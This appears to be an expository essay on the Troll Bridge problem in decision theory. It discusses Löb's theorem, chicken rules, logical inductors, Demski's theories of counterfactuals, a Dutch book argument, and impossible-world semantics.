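Demski shows that an agent that weighs risks can still refuse to cross the bridge. One might expect it to cross, because if it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

This agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves. Its chicken rule makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0 and stay if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise, it picks the act with the higher expected payoff conditional on that act, and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0.

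1. Suppose that PA proves S and that the agent crosses.
2. Either its probability of crossing was 0, or it expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. If its probability of crossing was above 0, it expected −10 from crossing, because it was certain of S. So it didn't cross for the second reason.
4. It therefore crossed because the probability was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

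The agent now values crossing at −10 and stays, whatever probability it gave to an explosion before it found the proof. The size of the loss from an explosion doesn't matter either, since the agent would give up 10 to avoid losing even a millionth of a unit.

The proof depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does in a tie. The proof fails if the agent crosses when there is a tie. But Demski points out that it works again if the troll also blows up the bridge after a tie. In general, the troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason", by the agent's own standards.

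The agent has to find this short proof and believe it, but it doesn't have to know every logical truth. Demski expects the result to hold for agents with limited computing time too, using a bounded version of Löb's theorem, though this requires further assumptions.

Some readers find the agent's reasoning sensible. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen leads to checkmate in four moves. The player believes that only bad players sacrifice their queen, and so expects to bungle the next four moves after a sacrifice. The player therefore doesn't make it. Demski later concedes that a move that looks bad can be evidence of further mistakes, but maintains that it isn't when those mistakes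 are the only reason the move looks bad. Demski also concedes that the agent that relies only on proofs may be reasoning sensibly. The agent with probabilities is harder to defend, because it could have taken a calculated risk.

### A troll that punishes exploration

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem. Like the chicken rule, it makes an agent take actions it doesn't favor, so the troll can punish exploratory crossings. Demski argues that a logical inductor exploring at random might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

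A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can also fail to cross if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner is exploring. But this failure depends on the learner's initial beliefs. If it expects crossing to go well, it crosses for that reason, receives 10, and keeps crossing. The troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings, but then nobody could build up such a record. The task would be impossible, so failing it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the learner's reasoning. In Troll Bridge, the agent could get 10 by crossing for an ordinary reason, but it decides not to cross because of its own proof.

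In *passing troll bridge*, Alexander Appel tried to build a logical inductor that crosses. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can buy unlimited shares in a sentence once the theorem prover has proved it, since they can't lose. If a proof of S appeared, they would push up the price of S, and the agent would stop crossing. Appel's version limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell. A wealthy trader can then keep the expected value of crossing high even after such a proof, so the agent might go on crossing safely. This means "if S is proved, S is true" no longer follows, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

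Appel calls the design "horribly hacky", and its success depends on a result about gambling that he is confident of but didn't prove. Some traders can also exploit the modified market, because its prices respond too slowly to proofs. Demski finds the approach unprincipled. Making the agent believe proofs faster would improve its beliefs but make it worse at crossing bridges.

### Two theories of counterfactuals

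In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes two theories that disagree about the proof. On the inferential theory, an agent works out what would happen if it crossed by adding "I cross" to what it knows and seeing what follows. A Bayesian agent does this by conditioning on crossing, and a proof-based agent does it by adding crossing as an axiom. Every step of the proof is valid on this theory, including the step where an agent that has proved S must expect −10 from crossing, because S and "I cross" together imply that outcome. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent treats its own act as evidence about itself, much as someone might refuse to smoke because smoking is a sign of a lesion.

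The subjective theory treats counterfactuals like probabilities. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but it leaves open how likely rain is. Similarly, an agent may hold almost any counterfactuals as long as they obey a few rules. The main rule is that if A is true, and C would be true if A were true, then C is true. An agent that thinks crossing would give it a utility of 10 can therefore test this by crossing.

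The subjective theory rejects step 3 of the probabilistic proof. Even if the agent is certain of S, it can believe that it would get 10 if it crossed. If it had crossed, it might have done so because crossing looked better, in which case the troll would leave the bridge alone. The agent also doesn't need the chicken rule, because its counterfactuals have values even for acts it is certain it won't take. But the theory equally allows an agent to believe that crossing would get it −10, or to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

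### A bet against disagreement

Demski thinks this is too permissive, because an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent faces a small version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the clear box, and $10 or nothing in the opaque box. The agent thinks it is 50% likely to take only the opaque box. If it holds the prediction fixed, it values taking one box at 0.5 × $10 = $5. But its expected winnings conditional on taking one box are $10.

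Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays the agent's winnings minus $5, and if it takes both, the ticket pays nothing. Buying the ticket doesn't affect the boxes, so the agent uses its ordinary probabilities to value the ticket at 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, and buys it.

When the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. The agent uses its counterfactuals to value the ticket. If it took one box, it would expect $5, so the ticket would be worth $5 − $5 = $0. If it took both, the ticket would also be worth nothing. Selling looks better either way, so the agent sells, losing 10 cents overall. The bookmaker used only numbers that the agent also knew.

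The argument assumes that the bets don't change what the agent does. Making the bets smaller doesn't guarantee this, because even a small bet can change which of two nearly equal options the agent chooses.

A more important assumption is that the agent gives the act a positive probability. In this example, the agent's counterfactuals favor taking both boxes by $1. If the agent knows this and knows that it will act accordingly, it is certain that it won't take one box, so the ticket is worthless to it. Demski replies that real agents usually can't predict their choices with certainty, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that are unsure what they will do. Even so, the Dutch book doesn't apply to acts that the agent has proved it won't take, and the own-action test is about the value of those acts.

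The argument can also fail when the act has a small positive probability. In a version of the cosmic ray case with the bills reversed, the agent takes the $10 unless a ray damages it, in which case it takes the $5 and needs $8 of repairs. Conditional on taking the $5, it expects to lose $3, but an undamaged agent that took the $5 would get $5. The corresponding ticket pays $8 if the agent takes the $5 with damaged circuits. An undamaged agent takes the $10 and sells the ticket back at a loss, while a damaged agent doesn't get to choose whether to sell, so it keeps the ticket and collects $8. The bookmaker therefore has no guaranteed profit, and the agent can reasonably keep two different values for the $5 bill.

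The Dutch book works best when the agent is undecided and its own deliberation determines what it does. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related case against causal decision theory. They describe a single choice in which someone who follows the theory loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book with choices at different times.

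### Demski's compromise

Demski's Dutch book argument supports making counterfactual and conditional expectations agree, but Troll Bridge is a reason not to calculate counterfactuals from conditional probabilities. The proposed compromise is that the two expectations should agree in real situations but can differ in hypothetical ones.

Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally. If PA proved S, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. Crossing would still look better, so the agent would cross, the troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10. So "if PA proves S, S is true" no longer follows, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove S. Without a proof of S, the conditional expectation can remain at 10, in agreement with the counterfactual expectation.

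The agent still needs a way to learn counterfactuals that agree with its conditional expectations. The small Newcomb problem shows why this is difficult. Suppose the agent mostly believes its choice doesn't affect the prediction, but one trader in its market bets that taking both boxes would pay only $1. The agent takes one box and gets $10. It now believes it would have got $11 by taking both, and the trader loses money. Since the agent didn't take both boxes, nothing it observes can show that the trader was right. Demski suspects the agent could go on believing it would have got $11 forever.

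One possible remedy is a conditional contract, which refunds the trader's money if the agent doesn't take the act in question, so the trader would lose nothing when the agent takes one box. Logical inductors can already produce bets like this from combinations of ordinary shares, but a proof of S would immediately fix their price. Demski wants contracts whose price changes only when the agent takes the act and sees the result, but admits that the idea "sounds like a huge hack". Using them means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, even for acts with a positive probability. The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, because a contract on an act it never takes would always be refunded.

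Demski had not built any version of the compromise. The compromise lacked a complete list of rules for counterfactuals and a proof that an agent would learn the right ones, and it was unclear how such an agent would handle blackmail cases like the one with the scandal. A reader who later asked about progress described a theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with its copies. The reader had not fully formalized the theory and had no account of learning. A 2026 discussion of *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* includes an AI-generated survey that lists Demski among researchers who consider decision theory unsolved, which is weak evidence of Demski's current view.

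Another reader objects that a different troll would defeat the compromise. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system X instead of PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X can reason about its own proofs as PA does, the original argument works inside X. Demski agrees and replies that X should be much weaker than PA. But Demski concedes that an agent with the wrong starting beliefs could still fail, and describes the aim as "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible", which doesn't show that refusing to cross is irrational.

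An agent that starts out believing that crossing would yield −10 never crosses, so it never tests this belief. The reader thinks the belief is still correct, because the bridge would blow up if that agent crossed. An agent given the opposite belief from the start does cross, but this doesn't explain how anyone could work out that belief from a description of the problem.

### Leaving out the reason for crossing

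In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can get the right values from a partial situation that leaves out its program. The same method works for the first version of Troll Bridge, in which the troll checks only whether PA is consistent. We keep the payoff rule but leave out the program. S no longer follows, because step 2 of the proof used the program to infer a successful search from crossing. Crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, so an agent that is 99% confident that PA is consistent values crossing at 9.8 and crosses.

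But total worlds also give a good answer here. On Lewis's theory, the closest world where the agent's body crosses the bridge contains a small miracle in the agent's circuits, but arithmetic is unchanged. PA is therefore consistent there, and crossing yields 10. An intervention on the act gives the same result. Eisenstat's diagnosis is that the proof reasons "causally backwards", from the agent's act to the search that caused it. Both theories avoid the problem because they cut this link.

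In the second version, the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses. A situation that leaves out the agent's program doesn't determine whether the agent's reason for crossing is that its probability of crossing was 0, so the agent can conclude only that crossing would bring 10 or −10. To decide how likely each outcome is, the agent needs some information about how it makes decisions, but if we put the whole program back into the situation, we can prove S again.

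We could keep only the fact that the agent's probability of crossing is above 0, and leave out the rule that turns its probabilities into actions. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, and crossing gives the agent a utility of 10. This is the right answer, but we had to understand the troll's rule and the proof before we could choose what to leave out. If the troll reacted to a different part of the agent's reasoning, we would have to choose differently.

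### Keeping the program and ignoring the proof

An agent could instead keep its whole program and use a semantics in which a proof of S doesn't determine what would happen if the agent crossed. If "the agent crosses" means that its program returns "cross", and the program in fact returns "stay", Lewis's theory makes every counterfactual about crossing trivially true. Fine's theory can do better if it includes an impossible state in which the program returns "cross", since the outcome of imposing that state could include a payoff of 10.

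Fine also accepts Entailment, the principle that if A entails C, then C would be true if A were. If "entails" covers everything PA can prove about the two programs, a proof of S again fixes the payoff at −10. So we have to limit Entailment to what follows by logic alone, without using the axioms of arithmetic or the text of the programs. With that limit, the agent can value crossing at 10 even if it supposes that PA proves S. It then crosses for an ordinary reason, and the argument fails at the same step as it does on Demski's subjective theory.

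Nolan's impossible worlds can also block the argument, even if each one settles every question. There could be an impossible world where the program returns "cross" and the agent gets 10, and it could be closer than any world where the agent gets −10. The argument fails because the semantics allows an impossible supposition to have sensible consequences, not because its states have gaps.

An agent that ignores proofs will miss useful ones. Suppose there is no troll, but the planks are rotten, and the agent proves from its weight and the planks' strength that crossing would yield −10. It should not cross. This conclusion has the same form as S, so the agent needs some way to tell this proof from the proof of S.

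Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests allowing proofs that go from the act to its effects and rejecting those that go from the act back to its causes. This rule would allow the proof about the planks and reject the proof of S. But it would have to treat logically equivalent sentences differently. "If the search fails, the agent stays" goes from cause to effect, while its equivalent, "if the agent crosses, the search succeeded", goes from effect to cause. Lewis's theory already allows this for counterfactuals, since "if A were true, C would be true" doesn't imply "if C were false, A would be false". Eisenstat writes that proofs in arithmetic don't yet have a good equivalent of cutting the links in a causal model.

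A strict ban on reasoning backwards would also cause trouble when an agent faces a copy of itself. If the agent can't infer anything about its program from its act, it may have to hold its twin's choice fixed, and it would value the $10 bill at nothing when the twin takes the $5. A narrower rule could let the agent prove that the two programs always return the same output before it supposes anything about its act. It could then use that fact but still not infer from crossing that its search had succeeded. This would handle both the twin and the first version of Troll Bridge, but someone would need to specify which facts an agent may carry into a supposition.

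Another reader suggests changing the logic so that a proof can't include an assumption that contradicts an earlier one. Demski replies that this would also rule out ordinary proofs, such as the proof that A implies "not not A", which starts by assuming A and then assumes "not A".

Even with the right restriction on proofs, the semantics doesn't determine the agent's payoff for crossing. Fine's outcome relation could assign 10 or −10 to the same impossible state. Demski's main rule, a form of modus ponens, would expose a wrong value of 10 as soon as the agent crossed. In Briggs's theory, modus ponens can fail only when the consequent is itself a counterfactual, so the theory would still allow this test of a payoff. A wrong value of −10 would never be tested, because it would keep the agent from crossing.
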